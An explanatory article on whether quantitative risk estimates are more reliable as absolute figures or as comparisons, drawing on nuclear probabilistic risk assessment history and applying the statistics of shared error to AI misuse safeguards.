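# Absolute and comparative uses of quantitative AI risk estimates

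## Absolute and comparative risk numbers

A quantitative risk estimate puts a number on how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began developing such estimates for nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Research groups have recently begun producing them for advanced AI systems, mostly for their misuse in cyberattacks and in making biological weapons. People use the numbers in two ways. An absolute estimate is a figure for one risk by itself, such as a 0.3% annual chance of a disaster. A comparative estimate is a statement about how two or more risks compare, such as that one safeguard leaves half as much expected damage as another.

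Many risk analysts trust comparisons between risks more than absolute estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, applies this idea to AI. In its example, two risk models disagree widely about annual damage but agree that intervention A is worth more than B, and B more than C. The paper suggests that agreement on this ranking may matter more for a decision than an accurate estimate of the amount of damage. If so, a company or regulator could choose sensibly between safeguards even if the overall risk were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Whether this holds depends on the kind of comparison and the source of the uncertainty.

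### Risk, and how analysts calculate it

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and distinguish a hazard, which is a source of risk, from a harm, which is the damage that follows. Under these definitions, an AI model's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard. To assess the risk it creates, someone has to estimate who would use the skill, how often, against whom and with what result.

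Much of this literature goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario has a probability and a consequence, and the risk is the whole list. The traditional definition, which the NRC repeats on its *Level 3 PRA Project* page, multiplies likelihood by consequences. The product is the expected harm, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run of years. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. For example, twenty losses of $1 million every year and a one-in-fifty yearly chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected harm of $20 million a year, but few people would call them the same risk. The worked example below still uses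 expected harm because it is a convenient single figure.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also known as quantitative risk assessment, estimates risk by breaking accidents into chains of events and giving each event a probability. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes how analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probabilities of the further failures that lead to the bad outcome, then add up all the sequences that end there. Suppose that a plant's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the backup pump then fails one time in 100. The frequency of reactor damage by this route is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year. Suppose also that the plant loses outside power once in ten years and that the emergency generators then fail one time in 5,000. The frequency by this second route is 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002 a year. The total is 0.00003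 a year, or about once in 33,000 years, and two-thirds of it comes from the loss of power.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. An earthquake that breaks the pipe may also wreck the pump, and in that case one in 100 is far too low. The NRC notes that analysts therefore pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once.

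Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply the same scheme to AI. Their unit is the pathway, one chain of events that leads from an AI capability to a harm. If a pathway has k steps and an attacker must succeed at all of them, its probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and if there are K independent pathways to the same harm, the probability that at least one succeeds is

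1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_K).

For two pathways with probabilities of 1% and 2%, the second formula gives 2.98% and plain addition gives 3%. Because the difference is so small, analysts of rare events can usually add the probabilities.

### An example with two safeguards

The research organisation SaferAI has built models of this type for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how they split the risk of each kind of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An invented example with the same four factors can show most of what matters about comparison.

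In a hypothetical case, 200 attackers use an AI system and make 5 attempts a year each. 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year. The developer is considering two safeguards. Safeguard A, perhaps a stricter identity check on new accounts, halves the number of attempts. Safeguard B, perhaps a filter that withholds the most useful technical help, cuts the success rate to 0.5% without changing the number of attempts.

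| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $20 million |
| Safeguard A | 500 | 2% | 10 | $10 million |
| Safeguard B | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | $5 million |

### What has to be true for each kind of number

Every entry in the last column is an absolute estimate, and an absolute estimate is true only if many things are right, starting with an exact definition of the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an AI system that rarely does harm in a single interaction is much more likely to do some harm during a year, because the probability accumulates over users and time. In the attacker example, the question "how likely is a successful attack?" has several correct answers. If attempts are independent, the chance of success is 2% for one attempt and about 10% for one attacker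 over a year, while the chance that at least one of the 200 attackers succeeds within the year is almost 100%.

The list of pathways also has to be complete, or the analyst has to allow for what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept the need for such a term but set it to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current methods therefore yield something like a lower bound on the risk. Finally, the absolute level of all four factors has to be right, since a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the result unless another error offsets it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) still aims at absolute estimates, but gives them in broad, order-of-magnitude bands rather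 than as precise probabilities.

A comparative estimate takes one of three forms. The least demanding is a ranking, such as "B leaves less expected harm than A." The ranking is correct whenever B's real figure is below A's, however wrong both estimates are. But ranking requires a single scale. Kaplan and Garrick drew risk curves for two designs, neither of which is plainly riskier, as when one has more small accidents and the other more large ones. An analyst can still rank the designs by reducing each curve to its expected harm, but the order then depends on that choice of measure.

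A ratio gives more information than a ranking, for example that safeguard A leaves twice as much harm as safeguard B. The ratio is correct only if any errors in the two estimates are proportional. It also depends on which quantity is compared. Suppose A averts $10 million of harm a year and leaves $10 million, while B averts $15 million and leaves $5 million. B is then twice as good measured by remaining harm, but one and a half times as good measured by averted harm. If the model has missed a route to harm that neither safeguard affects, the ratio of remaining harms is wrong but the ratio of averted harms is unchanged.

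B averts $5 million a year more than A. This difference is in dollars a year, like an absolute estimate, and it is correct only if the scale is also right. If a successful attack actually costs $10 million, the difference is $50 million a year, but the ranking and the ratio don't change. A buyer of safeguards needs to know the difference when B costs more than A. Marginal risk is also a difference, between the risk with an AI model and the risk in a baseline such as a world without it.

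Medical statisticians make the same distinction. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, sort measures of a treatment's effect into ratios and differences, and note that researchers typically analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale, where equal proportions are equal distances. Ratios are commonly believed in medicine to vary less than differences between studies, which would make them safer to apply to a new setting, but Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, report that other researchers have challenged the arguments for this belief. A developer who takes "B cuts success by three-quarters" from one group of attackers and applies it to another is similarly assuming that the ratio carries over, and should have evidence for that.

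### Shared and option-specific error

Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating comparison as a separate kind of result. They considered "relative risk" an awkward notion that analysts had introduced because they lacked confidence in the individual figures. They recommended stating the full uncertainty for each design and looking at the two side by side. This advice is sound but incomplete, because two wide uncertainty bands do not show whether the designs share the same uncertainty, and the case for comparison depends on their sharing it.

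A shared error affects every option in the comparison. The $1 million figure for a successful attack is used in the calculations for both A and B, so if it is too low, both results are too low. Shared errors can cancel when the results are compared. An option-specific error affects only one option, or affects the options by different amounts. For example, the 0.5% success rate under safeguard B might come from a test that gave attackers an afternoon to get round the filter, whereas real attackers have months. If they learn to evade it, B is worse than estimated while the estimate for A is unchanged, and the ranking may reverse.

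Whether a mistake affects both safeguards or only one depends on how the analyst set up the estimate, so it can be less obvious than in these two cases. A mistake in the 2% success rate without safeguards carries through to both if the evidence about B, the filter, is that it cuts success by three-quarters whatever the starting rate. If the 0.5% success rate with the filter was measured directly, the same mistake affects only A.

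Missing scenarios raise the same difficulty. Critics of the early reactor studies said they would never trust the results because no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the analysis of any alternative to reactors would also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot count against one option. This rebuts a critic who would reject reactors on that ground alone, but it does not show that the missing scenarios are equally likely or equally bad for every option. Where they are not, the omission is an option-specific error.

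### Three strengths of the claim

When someone says that risk numbers are good for comparison, the statement may have any of three meanings, here in order of ambition:

- Rankings of contributors within one model are reliable.
- Comparisons of safeguards on the same pathway are reliable.
- Comparisons across different hazards, or across different models, are reliable.

Contributors are the parts of a total, like the pipe break and the loss of power in the reactor example. Nuclear engineers have mostly been interested in comparing these. *First Report of the NRC PRA External Review Group* (Weeks 1993) reprints a July 1991 letter in which the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards called the bottom-line probabilities "among the weakest results of a PRA". In comments for the same report, Garrick stressed that a quantified model shows where a plant is vulnerable because it gives the analyst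 a set of accident scenarios to rank and analyze. Reviewers who examined six plant assessments for the NRC also looked first at changes in the order of the dominant accident sequences, and only secondarily at changes in core melt frequency, to judge how much extra analytical effort had mattered.

Comparing safeguards A and B is an example of the second claim, which neither implies nor follows from the first claim, about contributors. A ranking of contributors is exposed to separate errors in each estimate, because the frequency of pipe breaks and the failure rate of generators come from different data. Two safeguards on one pathway share most of their inputs, but their ranking depends on how well each one works, and a model can rank its contributors correctly without containing any evidence on that. One test of the first claim is whether independent analysts of the same system rank its contributors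 in the same order. Testing the second requires checking the estimated effects of the safeguards against trials or experience.

Most ambitiously, Murray and colleagues hope in their methodology paper that quantification will let people compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other sectors, even though these risks may have little in common. They are more guarded in their companion paper on cybercrime, where they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and offer comparisons within and between their nine models as a proof of concept. Jackson and colleagues warn that when several groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing the outputs is a separate problem. Their hopeful case, in which two models agree on the ranking of interventions A, B and C, avoids this problem because each model ranks the interventions on its own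 scale, so nobody has to compare dollar estimates across models.

Tests of AI systems have the same problem with scales. Evaluators often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw harmful output from a system that work, and compare the rates for different types of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that evaluators have no principled way to make the prompts equally difficult across types. A system might face a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level one on hate speech, and a higher rate on the first would then be no evidence that the system is more vulnerable there. According to the paper, the comparison makes sense if each set of prompts reflects typical real-world use, because the rates then describe how often the system produces harmful output in practice.

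## How the claim arose in nuclear and industrial safety

The view that risk numbers are more useful for comparison than as totals entered US regulation in the late 1970s, through a dispute about a study of nuclear reactors. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Rasmussen planned to calculate the probabilities of a huge number of chains of failures and add them up. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, accepted the plan but wondered whether they dared to attempt it.

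### The Reactor Safety Study

The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. US commercial reactors of the relevant types had by then operated for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count. They instead calculated the chance of one as 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. They estimated that the probability was uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

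The team used these figures in the executive summary to compare nuclear plants with other dangers. They wrote that fires, explosions, air crashes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. They estimated that 100 reactors were as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 or more. The figures for common accidents came from historical records, but the reactor figure came from a model, so any error in the model directly affected the ratio. Even with a hundredfold error, nuclear plants would still have ranked well below common accidents.

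The choice of which harm to count mattered more. The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the team had no figures for the delayed deaths that other disasters cause. WASH-1400 itself estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would kill fewer than ten people soon afterward, but would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

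In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing reported that the first official reviewers, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, found the study's team too optimistic about some consequences. The staff still agreed that the risk was very low and "on a comparative basis" smaller than most others.

### The Lewis committee

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In response, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that its error bounds were "greatly understated".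 They judged a factor of five too small but declined to give another number.

They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low because they had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had too few data for many components and had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. Both problems could make the estimate too low. The team had also given no credit for plant crews' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and this omission could make the estimate too high. In addition, the team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shut-off that, in one of the two, cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a certain type of fault by a factor of ten.

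The same committee counted "information about the relative probabilities of various accident sequences" among the study's main successes, but described the absolute side as only "the beginning of an effort". Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) as important contributors to the risk. The committee complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. In one practical success, engineers had dealt with a check valve problem, the largest contributor to core melt in one of the two reactors, wherever it applied.

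These examples show that the relative results were useful, but the committee had no independent ranking to compare them with, and its own findings gave reasons to doubt parts of the ranking. The committee was not convinced by WASH-1400's conclusion that fires and earthquakes were negligible contributors. In the earthquake analysis, it found a counting error and an incorrect method for estimating simultaneous failures. It also noted that two other researchers, using different assumptions, had calculated that earthquakes might contribute significantly.

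One of the statistical faults distorted comparisons more than it distorted the total. Rasmussen's team had sorted radioactive releases into categories by size and then "smoothed" the results, adding to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. Suppose one category has a probability of 1 in a million and the next has 1 in 10,000. Smoothing multiplies the first by eleven, to 11 in a million, but raises the sum of the two by only about a tenth. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" but noted that its overall numerical effect was not large.

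The members also disagreed about how far to trust the method. Some still worried that an important accident sequence was missing. Others thought unidentified sequences would multiply the total by a small factor at most, because in the three years since publication nobody had found one that doubled or tripled it. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that analysts could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience.

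### The 1979 policy

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the committee's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stated that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident. When it announced the study in October 1975, the NRC had called it realistic and soundly based. Yet in the 1979 statement the NRC also supported the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions.

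Instructions to the staff, issued the same day, explained how both could hold. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, set different terms for different uses:

- Staff could estimate the relative importance of accident sequences if these were similar enough that a lack of data would not invalidate the comparison.
- They could use the study's probabilities for "relative comparisons of alternative designs or requirements", provided that they took the committee's criticisms into account. The probabilities could not be the principal basis for any regulatory decision.
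- They could not estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data, and also had to quantify the uncertainties or at least support a cautious analysis.
- Anyone comparing nuclear with other risks had to show the wide range of uncertainty.

This is probably the clearest early statement of the claim in regulation, and it is more careful than most later ones. The similarity requirement limits the claim to comparisons where the same gaps in the data affect both sides. Two accident sequences that depend on the same pumps might qualify, but a pipe break and an earthquake might not, because the evidence on their frequencies has little in common. However, Chilk was passing on the Commission's orders and offered no evidence that comparisons within these limits were accurate.

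The distinction between absolute and relative uses suited the NRC. In December 1978, Harold Denton, who ran its reactor regulation office, had surveyed the staff and found that they were citing WASH-1400 more and more, although it had played a substantive part in only a few licensing matters. In one of these, they had used its overall probability of core melt as a benchmark for a proposed safety target. After the committee's report, the agency could hardly keep using the total this way. But abandoning the method would have meant losing what the committee considered the best available guide to priorities in reactor safety. Whether or not the commissioners intended a compromise, confining the method mostly to relative uses let the NRC accept the criticism and keep using the method. Relative uses also fitted much of the agency's ordinary work, such as deciding which safety problems to research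 or inspect first.

Operating experience could not have confirmed the total either. In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), Hendrie told a House subcommittee in February that the safety record supported the agency's approach. Licensed commercial plants had by then accumulated about 440 reactor-years. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts was 0.022. If the true chance was ten times higher, the expected number was 0.22 and the probability of having no melts was still about 80%, so a clean record did very little to show which figure was right.

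A month later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small opening, and its operators' mistakes turned the leak into a partial meltdown. WASH-1400 had singled out both small leaks and human error as contributors to risk. The accident fitted the study's total estimate less well, since a core-melt probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only about a 2% chance of any core melt in 440 reactor-years. One accident is weak evidence on either point, but it was consistent with the committee's view that the relative results were the better part of the study.

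### The 1985 audit

The Three Mile Island accident did more than the policy statement to bring the method into general use. According to the General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, published in June 1985, the NRC made little significant use of it until two official inquiries into the accident recommended it. Between 1975 and 1983, analysts completed at least 18 assessments besides the two in WASH-1400. The Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote the report in response to a concern that the NRC and the industry might rely too heavily on estimates of overall plant risk.

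The auditors concluded that the NRC was making reasonable use of the method. They accepted it as a way to find the greatest risks and the main contributors to them, but warned against using the end results "as the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions". The NRC agreed. The auditors attributed the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge. Analysts might miss events that could start an accident or change its course, lack reliable data, make poor assumptions where data were missing, or use computer models that misrepresented the plant. The NRC had begun a three-year, $25 million research programme on these problems, but the auditors expected it to leave many of them unresolved.

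All four can distort a ranking as well as a total. An event that the analyst has missed, for example, does not appear in the ranking. The General Accounting Office did not explain why an assessment should rank the contributors correctly when their total is so doubtful. It supported its favourable view with interviews, documents and cases in which an assessment had exposed a real fault. At one plant, the owners learned that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, and they quickly corrected the fault. Such a discovery is valuable, but engineers can confirm it by examining the wiring, whatever probability the model gives to a relay failure. It is therefore evidence that the analysis finds faults, but only weak evidence that it ranks them correctly.

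### Apostolakis's defence

George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who served on the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, defended the method more fully in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He described the last step of an assessment as ranking the accident scenarios by their expected frequency. The purpose, he wrote, is to learn how a system might fail and which kinds of failure matter most, "not to produce a set of numbers".

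His best example concerns the auxiliary power units of the space shuttle. Engineers using a traditional, non-numerical method had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. In a later quantitative assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the estimated probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the list. Apostolakis argued that managers can deal with 20 scenarios far more effectively than with 106. That is true if the 20 are the right ones, but the 99% is a share of the risk that the analysts modelled, so it cannot show whether they left out something important or misjudged a probability.

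Apostolakis made a much smaller claim for the total. He wrote that responsible groups never base a decision on the results alone, and he described good practice as "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning that the traditional requirements for testing, safety margins and backup systems remain largely in force. He also insisted that independent experts review the results before anyone uses them. But he still saw value in absolute estimates. He counted among the benefits of WASH-1400 its absolute finding that severe core damage was much more frequent than specialists had assumed. He also defended an early shuttle study that put the chance of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 flights, with 90% confidence. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or one in 57. He called the study's interval the right order of magnitude for a first attempt, and said he would expect closer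 agreement from the more experienced nuclear industry.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that plant risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. Apostolakis conceded that the method deals poorly with errors made during an accident, especially actions that make matters worse, and that it leaves out safety culture. He replied that it also leaves out the crews' ingenuity, which operating experience shows to be frequent. This is a fair answer to the charge that the total risk estimate is too low, because the two omissions affect the total in opposite directions. It is a weaker defense of the ranking of scenarios. Some accidents depend heavily on what the crew does and others hardly at all, so even if the omissions balance over the whole plant, they can put individual scenarios in the wrong order.

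The consequences of a wrong ranking depend on how people use it. In Apostolakis's account, an industry new to quantitative risk assessment begins by acting on unwelcome findings, such as a failure nobody had noticed. Once it has more confidence in the method, it also uses the low-ranked items to relax requirements that seem to add little safety. The US nuclear industry began to do this after the NRC issued guidance on plant changes in 1998. A mistake in the first stage usually means spending money on a minor problem, but in the second it can lead a plant to remove a protection it needed.

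### Guidance in other fields

Chemical companies received similar advice. In *A Manager's Guide to Quantitative Risk Assessment*, written for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, Arendt, Lorenzo and Lusby (1989) recommended the method as a rational basis for evaluating safety and "comparing improvement alternatives". They distinguished relative from absolute risk estimates and gave examples of the conclusions managers could draw from each. Like Apostolakis, they wanted the numbers to supplement established safety practice, not replace it. They presented the guide as the accumulated wisdom of practitioners, which is a reason to take it seriously but not a test of its advice.

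NASA uses risk estimates both comparatively and absolutely. In the presentation *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, NASA risk analyst Boyer (2017) recommends the method because it "identifies and ranks the risk contributors", so that engineers can concentrate on the largest. NASA also sets limits on the probability of losing a crew, and Boyer explains that analysts use the average of their estimates to verify that a design meets them. In his example the average is 1 in 90 and the 90% range runs from 1 in 127 to 1 in 63, a spread of only a factor of two. A range this narrow can hardly allow for failures from unknown or underappreciated risks, which Boyer warns the method is typically ineffective at identifying.

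Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff later made a broader claim for the method than the 1979 instructions had allowed. In a review of how they used it, they wrote that it could estimate both the "relative and absolute safety significance" of issues. The agency's advisory committee had been more critical of the absolute figures in its 1991 letter.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), made the boldest version of the claim. It wrote in the IAEA's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) that "by definition, relative conclusions are more reliable than absolute statements". The group gave no evidence for this and dropped the condition that the things compared should be similar.

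An assessment can stop at damage to the reactor core, go on to the release of radioactivity, or continue to the effects on people's health. The IAEA advisers put the 90% uncertainty range for core damage at roughly a factor of ten. For releases, it could extend over several factors of ten, and health effects added somewhat more. Engineers can rank the causes of core damage after the first stage, but a conclusion about whether the public risk is tolerable needs all three. Relative conclusions are therefore often safer in practice because they require fewer stages. But the absolute frequency of core damage also requires only the first stage, so this does not explain why a ranking of its causes should be more reliable than their combined frequency. Comparing two estimates does not in itself reduce uncertainty either, since if their errors are unrelated, their ratio is less certain than either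 estimate alone.

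## Why shared errors can cancel in a comparison

Relative conclusions are more reliable than absolute ones when the two estimates share most of their error. Simple algebra shows how much of the error they must share.

### One factor that multiplies both estimates

Suppose that two safeguards really leave harms of R_A and R_B, and that an analyst's estimates of both are wrong by the same factor k. The ratio of the two estimates is

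kR_B ÷ kR_A = R_B ÷ R_A

and k disappears. The ranking survives too, because multiplying two amounts by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. But the difference between the estimates is kR_A − kR_B = k(R_A − R_B), which is wrong by the whole factor k.

In the attacker example, having 2,000 attackers instead of 200 has the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost of an attack. With 2,000 attackers, safeguard A (the identity check) leaves $100 million of harm a year and safeguard B (the filter) leaves $50 million. B still leaves half as much harm as A, but the gap is $50 million instead of $5 million. If B costs $20 million a year more than A, the extra spending is worthwhile only in the case with 2,000 attackers.

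Many errors behave like k because the model multiplies its four inputs: attackers (N), attempts per attacker (a), success rate (p) and damage per success (d). Each safeguard multiplies one of these by a factor m, which is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. The ratio is therefore

(N × a × p × d × m_B) ÷ (N × a × p × d × m_A) = m_B ÷ m_A = 1/2

The analyst can be wrong about all four shared inputs at once, in any direction, without affecting the ratio. Only the evidence on m_A and m_B matters. This makes the ratio useful to a developer who can test a filter but has no way to count criminals. The errors cancel only if either safeguard would face the same attackers making the same attempts.

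An error that adds the same amount to every option's estimate cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, but not when they are divided. Researchers often work with this additive case when they use simulations to choose between designs. In *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, Song and Nelson show that the analyst can ignore a mistake in the input data if it shifts every design's result equally. They also give an example in which the shifts are unequal. A manager restocks when inventory falls below 20 units and must choose whether to fill up to 50, 55, 60 or 65. True demand averages 26 units a day, and 55 is the cheapest level. If the manager estimates demand at 25 or 27, all the costs change but 55 is still cheapest. At an estimate of 24 the cheapest level appears to be 50, and at 28 it appears to be 60. Filling up to 65 is not cheapest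 at any of these values, so the manager can rule it out without knowing demand exactly.

*Introductory Tutorial*, by He and Song, gives a general formula for such cases. In its simplest form, if a shared input is wrong by a small amount e, and the results for the two options change by x and y for each unit of that input, the estimated difference is wrong by about (x − y)e. This is zero if the options respond equally. Harm under the two safeguards responds equally on a logarithmic scale, because 1% more attackers means 1% more harm under either. If the options respond unequally, a shared error can reverse their ranking.

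### How much option-specific error a ranking can stand

Real estimates also contain errors of their own. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, each estimate has three parts:

log(estimate for A) = log(true harm under A) + S + E_A

log(estimate for B) = log(true harm under B) + S + E_B

S is the shared error, and E_A and E_B are the option-specific errors. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the logarithm of the estimated ratio, which contains E_A − E_B but not S.

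Statisticians measure the size of an error by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or by the square root of this, the standard deviation. If Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the total errors in the two logarithms, the variance of the error in their difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A,B)

The covariance, Cov(A,B), measures how much the two errors vary together. If the shared error S and the separate errors E_A and E_B are uncorrelated, the covariance equals the variance of S, and the variance of the difference A − B contains only the variances of E_A and E_B.

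When both estimates have the same standard deviation σ on a log scale and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the log of their ratio is 2σ²(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, this equals σ², so the ratio is as uncertain as either estimate alone. The ratio is therefore less uncertain than either estimate only if more than half of the error variance is shared.

For normally distributed errors, the probability that the estimates come out in the correct order is

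Φ( g ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

where g is the true gap between the logarithms and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used the same relation in 1927 to study how people judge which of two things is greater. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone worked in the opposite direction, from the share of judgments that favoured one item to the distance between the two.

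Suppose that safeguard A actually leaves three times as much harm as safeguard B, and that each estimate has a standard deviation of one power of ten. Each estimate then has about a one in three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the estimates are in the right order about 63% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.91, the order is right about 87% of the time, although each estimate is as uncertain as before. The table gives the probability of the correct order for other gaps and correlations, with the same standard deviation.

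| True gap | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.91 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 58% | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Threefold | 63% | 68% | 87% | over 99% |
| Tenfold | 76% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |

The attacker model can easily produce a correlation of 0.91. Suppose each of its four shared inputs has a standard deviation of a factor of three, and each safeguard's effect has a standard deviation of a factor of two. If all these errors are independent, each total has a standard deviation of almost exactly a factor of ten, and the two totals have a correlation of 0.91. Almost all of the uncertainty about the totals comes from the threat, and almost all of that cancels when the totals are compared.

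Even so, the ranking is far from certain. At this correlation, it has a 95% chance of being right only if one safeguard leaves at least about five times as much harm as the other. If the errors are independent, as in a comparison between unrelated hazards that are each uncertain by a power of ten, the gap has to be about 210-fold.

These probabilities depend on a correlation that analysts can rarely measure. They can calculate it from the model, as in the last example, but its accuracy then depends on how well the model divides inputs into shared and separate ones. The formula also uses the true gap, which nobody knows. An analyst who sees an estimated threefold gap and had no prior expectation about its size or direction can treat the same percentages as the probability that the observed order is right. Someone with good reason to expect the safeguards to be about equally effective should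 be less confident.

### Why overlapping ranges say little about the ranking

Suppose the analyst knows the safeguards' effects exactly but knows only that there are between 20 and 2,000 attackers. Safeguard A then leaves between $1 million and $100 million of harm a year, and B leaves between $0.5 million and $50 million. B leaves half as much harm as A at every number of attackers in that range. A reader who sees only the two harm ranges may still conclude that either safeguard could be better, because the ranges overlap from $1 million to $50 million. But B looks worse only if one compares B in a world with many attackers to A in a world with few.

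Reichert and Borsuk (2005) addressed the same difficulty in environmental modelling. In *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?*, they concluded that the predicted difference between two policies can be much less uncertain than the prediction for either, because the predictions depend on one another. The choice of policy can therefore matter even when the range of outcomes predicted for one policy is much wider than the expected differences between policies, which they observed is often the case. They illustrated this with a simple model of the phosphorus that reaches a lake under different cuts in discharges. The model was a teaching example, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does.

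If the ranges for two options are right and do not overlap, the ranking is settled. If they overlap, the ranking may be anywhere from certain to close to a coin toss, depending on how much of the error the options share.

### Dominance over a set of probabilities

In the theory of imprecise probability, an analyst whose evidence is too weak to support a single probability works with a set of probability functions that are all compatible with what is known. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing between options in this situation.

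One rule, interval dominance, rejects an option only if its highest expected value across a set of probability functions is below another option's lowest. A reader who checks whether two ranges overlap is applying this test. Another rule, maximality, rejects an option if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set, so each comparison uses the same probabilities for both options.

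Troffaes illustrates the difference between interval dominance and pairwise comparison with two bets on a coin whose probability of heads, p, lies between 28% and 70%. The first bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value lies between 1.12 and 2.80. The second pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value lies between 0.93 and 2.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so interval dominance rules out neither bet. But for any given p, the first bet's expected value is higher by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is positive whenever p is below 75% and therefore throughout the permitted range. Pairwise comparison therefore rejects the second bet.

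By the same reasoning, safeguard B dominates safeguard A, because the expected harm under B is half that under A whatever probabilities an analyst gives to the numbers of attackers between 20 and 2,000. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) judges the pairwise rule better founded and more useful than comparing intervals, but the pairwise rule takes more computation. For ten options it can require 90 calculations, one for each ordered pair, while the interval rule requires 20. Analysts can save work by first discarding the options that fail the interval test, because these would also fail the pairwise test.

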